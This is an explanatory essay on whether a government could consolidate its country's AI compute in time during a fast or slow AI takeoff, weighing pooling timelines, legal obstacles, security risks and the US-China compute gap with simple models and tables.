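# Could a government pool its country's AI compute before an AI takeoff ends?

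## What consolidation involves and how to compare it with a takeoff

Consolidating, or pooling, a country's AI development means putting several organizations' chips, researchers and model weights under the direction of one project. In the United States, rival companies hold most of these resources. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) defines such a program by three features: the government starts it, it consolidates private resources such as chips, and it spends about as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at their peaks. A government could also pool the chips companies already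 have and spend little on new ones.

Whether a government could finish pooling compute in time depends on how long the takeoff lasts. The takeoff is the period from AI that can automate most AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A fast takeoff lasts under about a year and a slow one several years or more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts the takeoff slightly earlier, at the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff but may still be worse than the company's best researchers at choosing experiments. It ends the takeoff when AI surpasses the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. Its simulations range from takeoffs of a few months to cases where progress stops accelerating until more chips arrive.

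### The national stock and the largest project

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. It can mean a stock of chips or the number of calculations those chips perform over some period. Because companies use different chips, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. The research group Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

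Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips and software can run the model. Because weights are data, they are much easier to move than chips, but copying a company's weights does not give a rival the experience of the people who trained them.

A country's total stock of compute is a poor guide to how much its best project can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers at the end of 2025, had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges are wide, especially for Google and Meta. The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, so a project that pooled the compute of all five would have about three and a half times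 as much as OpenAI.

The government could get more compute by also taking chips that no leading developer uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 totaled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and found that the five leading developers probably used less than half of those in operation. The rest ran recommender systems, smaller companies' models and other workloads. If the American share was near the 72% that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives for compute installed since 2022, the US had around 14 million H100-equivalents, or eight times OpenAI's stock, though some of those chips had not yet been installed. Berg and Ho, using 2025 data, thought consolidation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which they equated with about one year of normal growth.

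The companies that use compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. A government order that binds only the AI developers would therefore miss the companies that control the data centers.

### Four degrees of pooling

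In the lightest form of consolidation, a government acquires legal authority over the companies without moving anything. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats state control as a continuum, in which rules about a model's access or release fall well short of seizing a company. In the United States, the obvious instrument is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president allocate materials and facilities and require companies to put national-defense orders first. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggested that the government could use the act to monopolize the compute needed for large training runs, which would effectively ban such runs outside its own project without literally nationalizing the companies. People disagree about whether this is feasible, particularly without approval from Congress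 or the courts. Making companies comply may also take far longer than the day a president needs to sign an order.

A government can go further and reassign computing time in data centers that are already running, so that another team's work runs on the same chips. A commercial deal gives some idea of how fast this can happen. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to provide Anthropic with all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, "within the month", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* cites a SpaceX filing with reduced fees during a ramp-up in May and June, so the full handover may have taken closer to two months. Colossus 1 had roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, which is about 5% of what the five big developers used at the end of 2025.

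This is encouraging for pooling, but the conditions were favorable. Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month, and SpaceX wanted the money. Anthropic also planned to use the chips to answer subscribers' requests, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). Unlike training one large model, that work divides easily among separate machines. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who reports having worked for a few years on the technical side of a leading AI company, also expects that a government could repurpose existing capacity within weeks if the receiving company can get the hardware working for its own purposes.

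Linking several sites to train one model is harder. During training, chips repeatedly exchange results so that they all update the same weights, and chips in different states must do this over long-distance connections. Engineers need enough network capacity between the sites and software that tolerates delays. They may also have to make Nvidia's chips work alongside Google's or Amazon's. How long this takes depends heavily on how much of the network and software exists beforehand. The advantage is that no single place has to supply all the electricity. Berg and Ho projected that a consolidated American project would have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They calculated that it would draw 7.4 gigawatts, compared with an average of 5.7 gigawatts for New York City.

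Physically moving the chips to one place takes longest, unless a finished site with spare power is available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that large data centers take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of capacity, but at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, the compute of the five big developers would need almost seven gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives similar lead times: almost none to rent a small number of chips, about half a year to buy a larger number, and two to three years to build a very large data center or power plant. To get results within a fast takeoff, a government would have to rely mostly on reassigning computing time, perhaps also linking some sites.

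### Stages, overlaps and the start date

The technical work takes up only part of the time needed for consolidation. Officials have to notice that a takeoff is near or under way, issue orders, deal with companies that bargain or sue, and then carry the orders out.

A government could take a long time to notice a jump in AI capability. The Cairo Review lists learning about such a jump too late as one possible trigger for tighter state control. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day route for companies to give the US government access to models before release, but a company could use a model for its own research for months before planning any release. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about safety reporting inside a government project, recommends reports at regular intervals, after set increases in compute, and whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list. Urgent reports could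 use a channel like CRITIC, the American system for critical intelligence, which in its first year cut delivery times to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Similar reporting rules for private companies would shorten the noticing stage, but someone would still have to recognize that a result is worth reporting, which is harder than sending the report.

Several of these stages can overlap. Lawyers can draft orders years ahead, and engineers can prepare the links between sites while executives negotiate. A lawsuit need not delay the work unless a court suspends the order. Suppose noticing and ordering take a month each, and bargaining and execution take three months each. The total is eight months if the stages run one after another, but five if execution runs alongside bargaining. Planning cannot remove every dependency. The project cannot run anything on chips it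 cannot access, and a government is unlikely to issue a drastic order before it sees a reason for one.

Consolidation may also set back AI development before any chips change hands. In jhallard's thought experiment, a company under government pressure takes twice the normal time to deliver a modified model, senior researchers leave, and investors become nervous, all before the government has seized any chips. On this view, lost progress should be counted from when coercion starts. The losses may be smaller during a takeoff because, according to the same essay, a company depends less on employees who can quit as AI takes over research.

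### When pooling pays

A simple calculation shows how these quantities trade off. Let T be the length of the takeoff and C the time that consolidation takes, both in months and starting at the same moment. Let s be the fraction of normal progress that the country's leading project loses during consolidation. Afterwards, the pooled project advances m times as fast as the leading project would have on its own.

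Without pooling, the leading project makes T months' worth of progress. With pooling, it makes (1 − s)C during consolidation and m(T − C) afterwards. Pooling comes out ahead if the second total is larger, which simplifies to

(m − 1)(T − C) > sC

The left side is the extra progress after consolidation, and the right side is the progress lost during it. If C = 6 months, s = 0.3 and m = 1.5, the project loses 1.8 months of progress during consolidation. Each month afterward gains an extra half month of progress, so the project needs 3.6 months to make up the loss, and the threshold is T = 9.6 months. With pooling, a 12-month takeoff yields 13.2 months' worth of progress, while an 8-month takeoff yields only 7.2.

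These inputs are illustrative, and m is especially uncertain. It should be well below the multiple by which compute grows, because research also needs ideas and some steps have to happen in sequence. Berg and Ho mention smaller trial runs, which reduce the risk of a large one and take time however many chips are available. But the AI Futures Project expects a shortage of compute for experiments to increasingly hold back a project that has automated its coding, and more chips would relieve that shortage. The compute multiple could also shrink before any takeoff starts. Epoch AI has found that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, and the larger the leading project's share of the national stock, the less it would gain from pooling.

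The threshold can be rewritten as C × (1 + s/(m − 1)), so it grows in proportion to the time that consolidation takes. With s kept at 0.3, it varies as follows:

| Time to consolidate | Threshold if m = 1.2 | Threshold if m = 1.5 | Threshold if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.5 months | 4.8 months | 3.9 months |
| 6 months | 15 months | 9.6 months | 7.8 months |
| 12 months | 30 months | 19.2 months | 15.6 months |

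Each month's change in the start date moves the threshold by a month. If the government begins consolidating three months into the takeoff, the threshold in the worked example rises from 9.6 to 12.6 months, so a 12-month takeoff no longer justifies pooling. If it begins four months before the takeoff, the threshold falls to 5.6 months. The risk of starting early is that a government acting on a false alarm slows its leading project without any benefit.

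The model's main simplification is to weight every month equally. Progress accelerates in a takeoff, so late months count for more than early ones. This seems to favor pooling, since its losses come early and its gains come late. Suppose that in the 8-month takeoff, each of the last two months brings as much progress as three early ones, regardless of what the project did before. Pooling then loses 1.8 early months' worth of progress and gains 3, so it now comes out ahead.

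But that assumes the acceleration arrives on a fixed date. According to the AI Futures Project, a fast takeoff usually requires a feedback loop in which each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last. A project that loses ground early would then reach the period of fastest progress later. In the 8-month case, the pooled project is only as far along after six months as it would have been after 4.2 months without pooling. Even if it then moves one and a half times as fast, it reaches superintelligence about half a month later than it would have otherwise. In the 12-month case, it gets there about 0.8 months earlier. Near the end of an accelerating takeoff, even a few weeks could make a large difference in capability.

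## Could a government pool compute during a fast takeoff? The opposing views

Writers on both sides mostly agree that a government would do badly if it began pooling compute halfway through a fast takeoff. They disagree about whether it would begin earlier and how much it could achieve without formally taking over the companies.

### The case that pooling would come too late

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the faster a takeoff is, the more a state must rely on what it prepared beforehand. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, which leaves time for little more than a simple action planned in advance. A six-month takeoff would fall in his moderate category, which covers months or years. People could then use existing institutions, but they would not have time to build new ones or solve complicated coordination problems. Pooling compute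 could draw on the existing Defense Production Act, but it would also need a new merged project with its own managers, security rules and shared software.

Bostrom nevertheless thought that governments could seize individual projects. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes a passage in which intelligence agencies start monitoring AI researchers once prestigious scientists think superintelligence may be close, and a state could then promptly nationalize any project that made enough progress. Carrigan calls this politically naive, partly because Bostrom writes as though technology companies were not already closely tied to the national security establishment. Even if Bostrom is right, pooling several projects would be much harder than seizing one. If a government put its own officials in charge of the leading company but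 left the rivals' chips where they are, the largest project would have no more compute than before.

Officials may also have much less time than the length of the takeoff suggests. In one of Bostrom's examples, AI takes nine months to go from human level to the point where its own work drives most of its further improvement, then three more months to reach superintelligence. Officials who waited for that point would have only three months left. If consolidation slowed the leading project by 30% while it was under way and then made the project one and a half times as fast as normal, the government would have to finish consolidating in less than two months to achieve a net gain in progress.

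Government usually works more slowly than a fast takeoff would require. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid AI progress would force the world to handle major problems far faster than human institutions are designed to, without time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Even the voluntary scheme for early access to AI models was delayed. The Cairo Review reports that the White House pulled back the executive order in late May 2026 and then released a slightly modified version, which reflected disagreement inside the administration.

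The same article predicts that American control over AI will tighten in three stages before outright nationalization becomes a serious option. The government would first get information about models and computing clusters, then require its approval for some training runs and releases, and finally direct computing capacity and take priority access to chips and power. Pooling could begin only at the end of this process.

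Analysts often call this path soft nationalization. Some who think it is the most likely outcome expect government involvement to grow over two to five years, as politicians come to share AI researchers' concerns. They think full consolidation is unlikely because the government can get most of what it wants without ownership, by vetting employees, restricting who may use a model, or influencing how companies allocate their compute. Taking ownership would require overriding a long American preference for private competition and separating AI labs from trillion-dollar companies that have built their plans around them.

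A process lasting two to five years would be far too slow for a fast takeoff. But that estimate assumes that politicians respond to AI about as quickly as they respond to other technologies. Officials who believed that superintelligence was months away might accept legal problems and economic damage that seem unacceptable now. The Cairo Review predicts the gradual path unless a sudden jump in capability changes the political calculation.

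A government might also decide that it doesn't need a national project. The US military depends on electricity, steel and jet engines, but private companies supply them and the government guards only the last steps of weapons production. The government oversees an unusually large part of the supply chain for nuclear weapons. If AI becomes militarily useful only in combination with secret data and equipment, officials could protect the data and equipment and buy the AI like any other customer. This argument is less convincing during a takeoff, when a model that can do most AI research is extremely valuable by itself and can do more research with more compute.

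Even a determined government would face legal obstacles and opposition. According to the Cairo Review, a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that would be difficult to resolve quickly. Wong and Shroff report in *What happens if America nationalizes AI* that the government would have to pay companies for any property it seized. Some opponents object on principle. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution eventually produces demands for central control.

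Perhaps the most worrying point comes from Harris and Harris (2025), who want the US to prepare for a national project. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for Gladstone AI, they think Congress could fund one on an unprecedented scale. But they expect this to become politically realistic only after AI has shown abilities that obviously resemble those of weapons of mass destruction, which they think would be too late to start a project with reasonable security. If they are right, the evidence that persuades Congress may arrive at about the same time as the takeoff. This problem is worst for a project that needs new buildings and huge appropriations, and less severe for one that reassigns time on existing chips, because that takes less of both.

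### The case that pooling could come in time

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential forecast of a government AI project in "The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*. He compares the likely course of events to the American response to Covid. In late February 2020 almost nobody took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of GDP. Aschenbrenner expects alarming demonstrations, such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself, to help convince scientists, executives and officials that superintelligence is near. The government would then act late and clumsily, but on an enormous scale.

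Aschenbrenner thinks the government could do this without literal nationalization. The AI developers, the cloud companies and the government might set up a joint venture and work together much as Boeing and the Pentagon do. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. This could be faster, since a company that signs an agreement has less reason to sue. But it would still have a strong reason to haggle over its share of the new venture, and could do so for months unless the government had a credible threat.

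The Covid response is good evidence that a government can go from complacency to drastic orders in weeks. It is weaker evidence about how quickly anyone could carry out a merger, because closing businesses and sending out money didn't require rival engineering teams to share their machines and methods.

Aschenbrenner's other comparison, the atomic bomb, is less encouraging. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive just $6,000 for research. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter, believed that official slowness had delayed the project by at least a year. If a government again took more than two years to act on a warning, a fast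 takeoff would be long over by then.

But Aschenbrenner expects the warning to come earlier. In Situational Awareness, he forecasts that the project will start between late 2026 and 2028. By 2028 or 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will have begun, and superintelligence will follow by 2030. He considers the government's start date a major uncertainty and favors a couple of years' head start, to leave time to run a crash program on security, brief key officials and create a merged lab that functions. This supports the view that a government could start in time, but it gives little reason to think that one that first reacts during the takeoff could do so.

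Harris and Harris reach a similar conclusion for more physical reasons. They spent a year investigating how a national project could work and interviewed over 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, AI researchers and executives of companies that build data centers. They expect the government to realize suddenly that it needs a project, too late for many of the necessary preparations. Moving production of critical components to the US or its allies would take years, and they don't think anyone can make existing data centers secure enough against China. In April 2025 they warned that the US might have to start building a secure gigawatt-scale data center within months.

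Security matters partly because a pooled project is a tempting target. One special forces operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data center. The site's head of security thought the $2 billion facility would then be offline for at least six months and perhaps a year. In a fast takeoff, losing the main site for that long would probably cancel out all the gains from pooling.

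Their security standard also rules out linking campuses in different states, which is one of the quicker ways to pool compute. Intelligence specialists told them that the links would be too vulnerable, even over dedicated fiber. The project would then have to put its main cluster in a single region, which a government could hardly do within a year unless construction was already well advanced. A government that accepted more risk could link the sites it had. Estimates of how long pooling takes therefore depend heavily on how secure the project has to be.

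Companies and officials would have less to argue about during a takeoff if they agreed on some terms beforehand. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for the whole project, given that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of federal discretionary spending. They suggest letting private investors keep earning returns, for example by dividing revenue according to each company's market value when the labs merge. They would also limit the government mainly to supervision, because most of the specialists they asked thought it would be bad at running the project from day to day.

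### Starting before the takeoff

A government that starts early can take much longer to consolidate. In a six-month takeoff, again with a 30% loss of progress during consolidation and a pooled project that is one and a half times as fast, a government that begins when the takeoff does has to finish within 3.75 months to come out ahead. If it begins six months earlier, it can take up to 7.5 months.

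A government could also start preparing early and wait for stronger evidence before taking control. It could draft orders, prepare links between sites, count the chips and agree on compensation while the companies carry on with their own work. Harris and Harris recommend several measures that make sense even without a national project, such as having people with experience of sabotage look for weaknesses in new data centers. Preparations like these would slow the leading company only a little, so a false alarm would do much less harm than if the government had already merged the companies.

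Stronger evidence may not arrive in time. If AI takes over a wide range of ordinary jobs a few years before it can automate AI research, the economic disruption would give politicians warning well before the takeoff. But if the same generation of models can do both, the first unmistakable warning would come only as the takeoff begins. In June 2026 the Cairo Review suggested that AI capable of improving itself might be less than a year away. It also cautioned that there would be no single moment like the first atomic test, which would make it hard for officials to know when to act.

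Economic disruption is already creating some political pressure. Fortune (2026) reported in June that technology companies had laid off more than 142,000 people that year, and that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its 2024 peak. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, warned other executives that people who want to nationalize the AI companies had the momentum. But the layoffs are an imperfect measure of what AI can do. Karp also complained that companies blame AI for job cuts because investors reward them for it.

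### How much compute a national project could command

The potential gain from a national project is large. Berg and Ho based the project's budget on spending in the peak years of the Manhattan Project (0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion in 2025) and Apollo (0.8%, or $244 billion).

Berg and Ho used two methods to estimate the largest training run a government project could carry out. In the first, the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware that becomes 30% more cost-effective each year. If the chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, using 8-bit arithmetic, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. In the second, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales and the American share of the world's AI compute to the end of 2027. The resulting 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline figure,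 2 × 10²⁹, is between these results. It is around 500 times the compute of the largest training run known when they wrote, and 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

Electricity was not the main obstacle in their analysis, even though the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts. Power plants larger than three gigawatts have taken about five years to build. But the US already had plans for 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could direct much of it to the project or requisition power from nearby plants.

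Berg and Ho calculated that a full national project would speed up the growth of training compute by about two years. Pooling alone would increase compute fourfold or fivefold, which accounts for about one of those years. A fast takeoff would leave little time to add chips and power plants, so the one-year gain is the more relevant estimate.

Berg and Ho didn't estimate how long consolidation would take. They assumed ample investment and political support, and acknowledged that they had left out possible difficulties in obtaining the chips, such as a sharp rise in prices or a war over Taiwan that interrupted supplies. The project also had two and a half years to reach its target when they published the calculation in July 2025. Their work is good evidence of what a government could achieve with an early start and political support, but much weaker evidence of what it could achieve if it started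 during a takeoff.

### How the forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness predicted that the mood in Washington would become somber around 2026 or 2027, and it has changed much as he expected. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic has kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency has reportedly used it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. According to jhallard, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 after threatening it with the Defense Production Act.

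The national project has not appeared. At the end of October, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was still calling for a takeover, and in early December the leading AI companies remained private rivals. The forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true. But an alarming demonstration has already happened, and the government responded by seeking earlier access to models and more say over their release, without combining anyone's compute. This response fits soft nationalization, but Aschenbrenner also expected the government to move slowly at first, so the evidence only modestly favors the gradual view.

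The delay is more serious for projects that depend on construction. Harris and Harris thought in April 2025 that work on a secure site might have to begin within months to be of any use. If they were right, a government that starts now may have to choose between a less secure project and a late one. Berg and Ho's target is also close. A government that wanted to finish a 100-day training run by the end of 2027 would have only nine or ten months left to assemble the chips.

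Recent calls for nationalization have had aims other than pooling compute. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose nationalizing the two companies if investors reject them. Ackerman calls for nationalization to keep oligarchs from controlling a dangerous technology. A government could adopt either proposal and still run the companies separately. But nationalizing them would settle many of the legal questions, which would make a later merger faster.

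### The facts in dispute

If a takeoff lasts only three or four months, pooling has almost no time to help unless the government began beforehand. A takeoff of nearly a year might leave enough time for a consolidation that takes six or seven months. The start date depends on when officials see evidence that convinces them, and that could happen years before AI automates research or only afterward.

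The two sides also disagree about how quickly companies would comply. Aschenbrenner expects them to accept a merger, while skeptics expect long disputes over compensation and constitutional limits. The technical work could take weeks if the government only reassigns existing chips, but years if it requires a new site that can withstand foreign sabotage. As for staff, Aschenbrenner expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location and form the core team, whereas jhallard expects senior researchers to leave a company that comes under government pressure.

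## Would a slow takeoff help lagging states? The opposing views

A takeoff lasting several years would give Washington time to settle lawsuits, link data centers and perhaps build new ones, but other governments would have the same time. A lagging state, one whose best AI project is behind the leader's, could use it to pool its chips, copy foreign ideas and make more chips. Most writing on the question is about China, which has the second-largest national stock of compute. The US has by far the largest, but it is divided among rival companies, so a smaller country that pooled its chips could end up with a project about as large as a US company's.

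### Why time might favor the laggard

In *Why America Wins* (2025), the AI Futures Project mainly argues that China will not catch up soon, but the essay also contains much of the case that a lagging state could. Its premise is that success in AI depends on how much compute a single project has. If China concentrates its chips better than the US does, it could catch up or even lead.

The essay defends *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, in which China stays three to six months behind the US through 2028. China starts pooling compute in 2026 and has nearly finished by 2027. It has 15% of the world's AI compute and puts 10% into one national effort, while the American companies stay separate. The group considered these assumptions generous to China and still expected a modest American lead.

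That forecast depends on an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. The group agreed that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s. By then China might be making large numbers of advanced chips, and its plentiful electricity would matter more. At present chips are scarcer than power, so spare power stations don't help much.

This argument depends partly on when the takeoff happens, since China would have more chips in 2032 whether the takeoff was fast or slow. But a slow takeoff also gives warning, so a government that saw it under way could still pool its compute and benefit. A government surprised by a fast takeoff in 2032 would have the same problem that Washington has now.

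The group has since moved its dates later. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act. The project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in an interview that month for 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that his median estimate for when AI research would be fully automated was the end of 2028. On those dates, the takeoff would run up to 2030, the year in which the 2025 essay expected the American lead to shrink to almost nothing if export controls stayed weak.

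Forecasts of national shares look less favorable to China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work, measures compute by the power it consumes. It puts China's share of the world's compute at about 11% now and 15% by 2031, when the US would still have a little under 70%. If so, a few extra years would bring China only slightly closer in total compute, and it would have to rely mainly on pooling to catch up.

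China may also not want a national project. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. They want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. That goal is a reason to leave chips spread among many users.

### What pooling does to the gap

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%. Epoch AI found nearly the same split among large computing clusters in May 2025. The AI Futures Project expected the leading American company to have 15–20% of the world's compute in 2026 and 2027, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. The American company would then have 15 to 20 times as much compute as DeepSeek. A Chinese pool with 10% of the world's compute would reduce that ratio to between 1.5 and 2.

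Such a pool would use two-thirds of China's stock. If the US also pooled two-thirds of its own, its pool would hold 50% of the world's compute, five times as much as China's. In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the president does something similar, using the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing companies' projects and sell most of their compute to the leader, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%.

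The table shows how many times larger the biggest American project would be than the biggest Chinese one.

| | China stays split | China pools two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| US stays split | 15–20 | 1.5–2 |
| US pools two-thirds | 50 | 5 |

The left-hand column probably overstates how much China would gain from pooling, because other Chinese companies may have much more compute than DeepSeek. ByteDance is linked to a cluster in Malaysia that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats as the biggest variable in its estimate of the compute China rents abroad. If the largest Chinese company had 3% of the world's compute, the American leader would start with five to seven times as much, and pooling would multiply the compute of China's largest project by about three instead of ten.

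The totals have also changed since 2024. ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Roughly a million of the 2.8 million were in other countries, where Chinese customers rented them. About half of the 1.8 million in China were domestic chips, and the rest were split almost evenly between legal imports and smuggled chips. Europe 2031 uses a lower figure, about 5% of the world's H100-equivalents, or one million.

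The next table shows how a pool of two-thirds of China's stock would compare with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the 6.1 million used by the five leading American developers, and two-thirds of an American stock of about 14 million.

| China's stock | Chinese pool | OpenAI ÷ pool | Five developers ÷ pool | Two-thirds of US stock ÷ pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million, including rented chips | 1.9 million | 0.9 | 3.3 | 5 |
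| 1.8 million, in China only | 1.2 million | 1.4 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 million, the lowest estimate | 0.7 million | 2.6 | 9 | 14 |

On the highest of these counts, China could have assembled a project slightly larger than OpenAI. But more than a third of that stock is rented chips, which the US could try to cut off, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use them for large training runs from so far away. The count may undervalue Nvidia's H20 chips. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but they add only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit ignores memory. The H20 is good at running finished models, which a project whose researchers are mostly AIs would do a lot. On the other hand, the count may overstate Chinese chips, since it is unclear whether their performance matches their specifications.

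American companies could enlarge their projects without government help. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google owns the equivalent of about five million H100s, well above the central estimate for all of China. Google could triple Google DeepMind's compute by reassigning its own chips, though it would have to take them from cloud customers and its advertising business.

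The market is also concentrating compute without government action. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both trends continued and China's total grew as fast as the world's, OpenAI would go from having 1.4 times as much computing power as a pool of the chips in China to about 2.6 times as much in two years. A slow takeoff would therefore give the American leader time to grow at its domestic rivals' expense. OpenAI can't outgrow the world's total indefinitely, because the leading developers would eventually be using most of the world's chips.

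### How long catching up takes

Suppose a follower is g months behind and moves at r times the leader's pace. In a month the leader makes one month's worth of progress and the follower makes r, so the gap shrinks by r − 1. The follower catches up after

g / (r − 1) months

If a follower moves at the same speed as the leader, the gap stays the same, and if it moves more slowly, the gap grows. A follower that starts six months behind and moves 25% faster than the leader needs 24 months to catch up, and one that starts three months behind needs 12.

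The time needed to consolidate adds to the time needed to catch up. If pooling takes six months and the follower keeps pace with the leader meanwhile, it catches up after 30 months. If it manages only 80% of the leader's pace during those six months, the gap first widens to 7.2 months, and pooling and catching up together take almost three years. Only a slow takeoff would last long enough in either case.

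A follower whose pooled compute is smaller than the leader's would also struggle to move 25% faster. Suppose, for illustration, that research speed rises with the square root of compute. The follower would then need about 1.6 times the leader's compute to achieve r = 1.25. If the leader instead has 1.5 times the follower's compute, r is about 0.8, and the follower loses another 2.2 months each year. Without pooling, the follower would have a fifteenth of the leader's compute and lose almost nine months each year. Pooling would prevent most of that lost time, but the follower would still fall further behind.

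A slightly larger pool doesn't help much either. On the most favorable 2025 count, China's pool would have had 7% more compute than OpenAI. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, China would need about 14 years to close a six-month gap. Even if speed rose in proportion to compute, China would need seven years.

These calculations leave out talent. China has four times the population of the US and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project doubts that this gives China an advantage in AI, because the US attracts researchers from around the world, and it argues that even two to four times the talent would hardly matter. In its model, if AI multiplies the research workforce by 1,000 and every worker is as good as the best human, progress is only 25 times faster, because experiments need compute.

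That comparison is less reassuring than it looks. If research speed rose with a constant power of talent, the model's figures would imply that two to four times as many researchers make progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. Some of the 25-fold gain comes from better researchers, not just more of them, so the effect of numbers alone should be smaller. But a follower needs only a modest speedup to offset a compute pool that is somewhat too small.

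Compute alone also doesn't explain how close AI developers have stayed in recent years. A developer like DeepSeek, with a fifteenth of the leader's compute, should have fallen far behind within a couple of years, but the AI Futures Project put the leading companies in both countries within about a year of each other. It attributes this to the companies constantly learning each other's methods.

### Whether the leader can keep its ideas

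A company can learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it, reading published papers, hiring people who worked on it, and spying. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says they are close to the frontier partly because of talent and loopholes in export controls, and partly because of large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and an end to distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A follower progressing 25% faster than the leader would then need four to eight years to catch up.

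Copying lets a follower with less compute move faster than the leader for a while, because repeating a discovery takes less work than making it. But the follower loses this advantage once it runs out of discoveries to copy. If a new method takes four months to spread, a follower that relies on copying stays about four months behind, however long the takeoff lasts. Stealing model weights has a similar limit. The thief gets a model as good as the leader's was on the day of the theft, and from then on depends on its own compute and researchers. In *AI 2027*, China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights but never closes the gap.

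A leader that kept its ideas secret could do much better. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) estimated at least a 30% chance that one project could gain the power to dominate all its rivals even if AI progress were gradual. Kokotajlo adopts the researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years.

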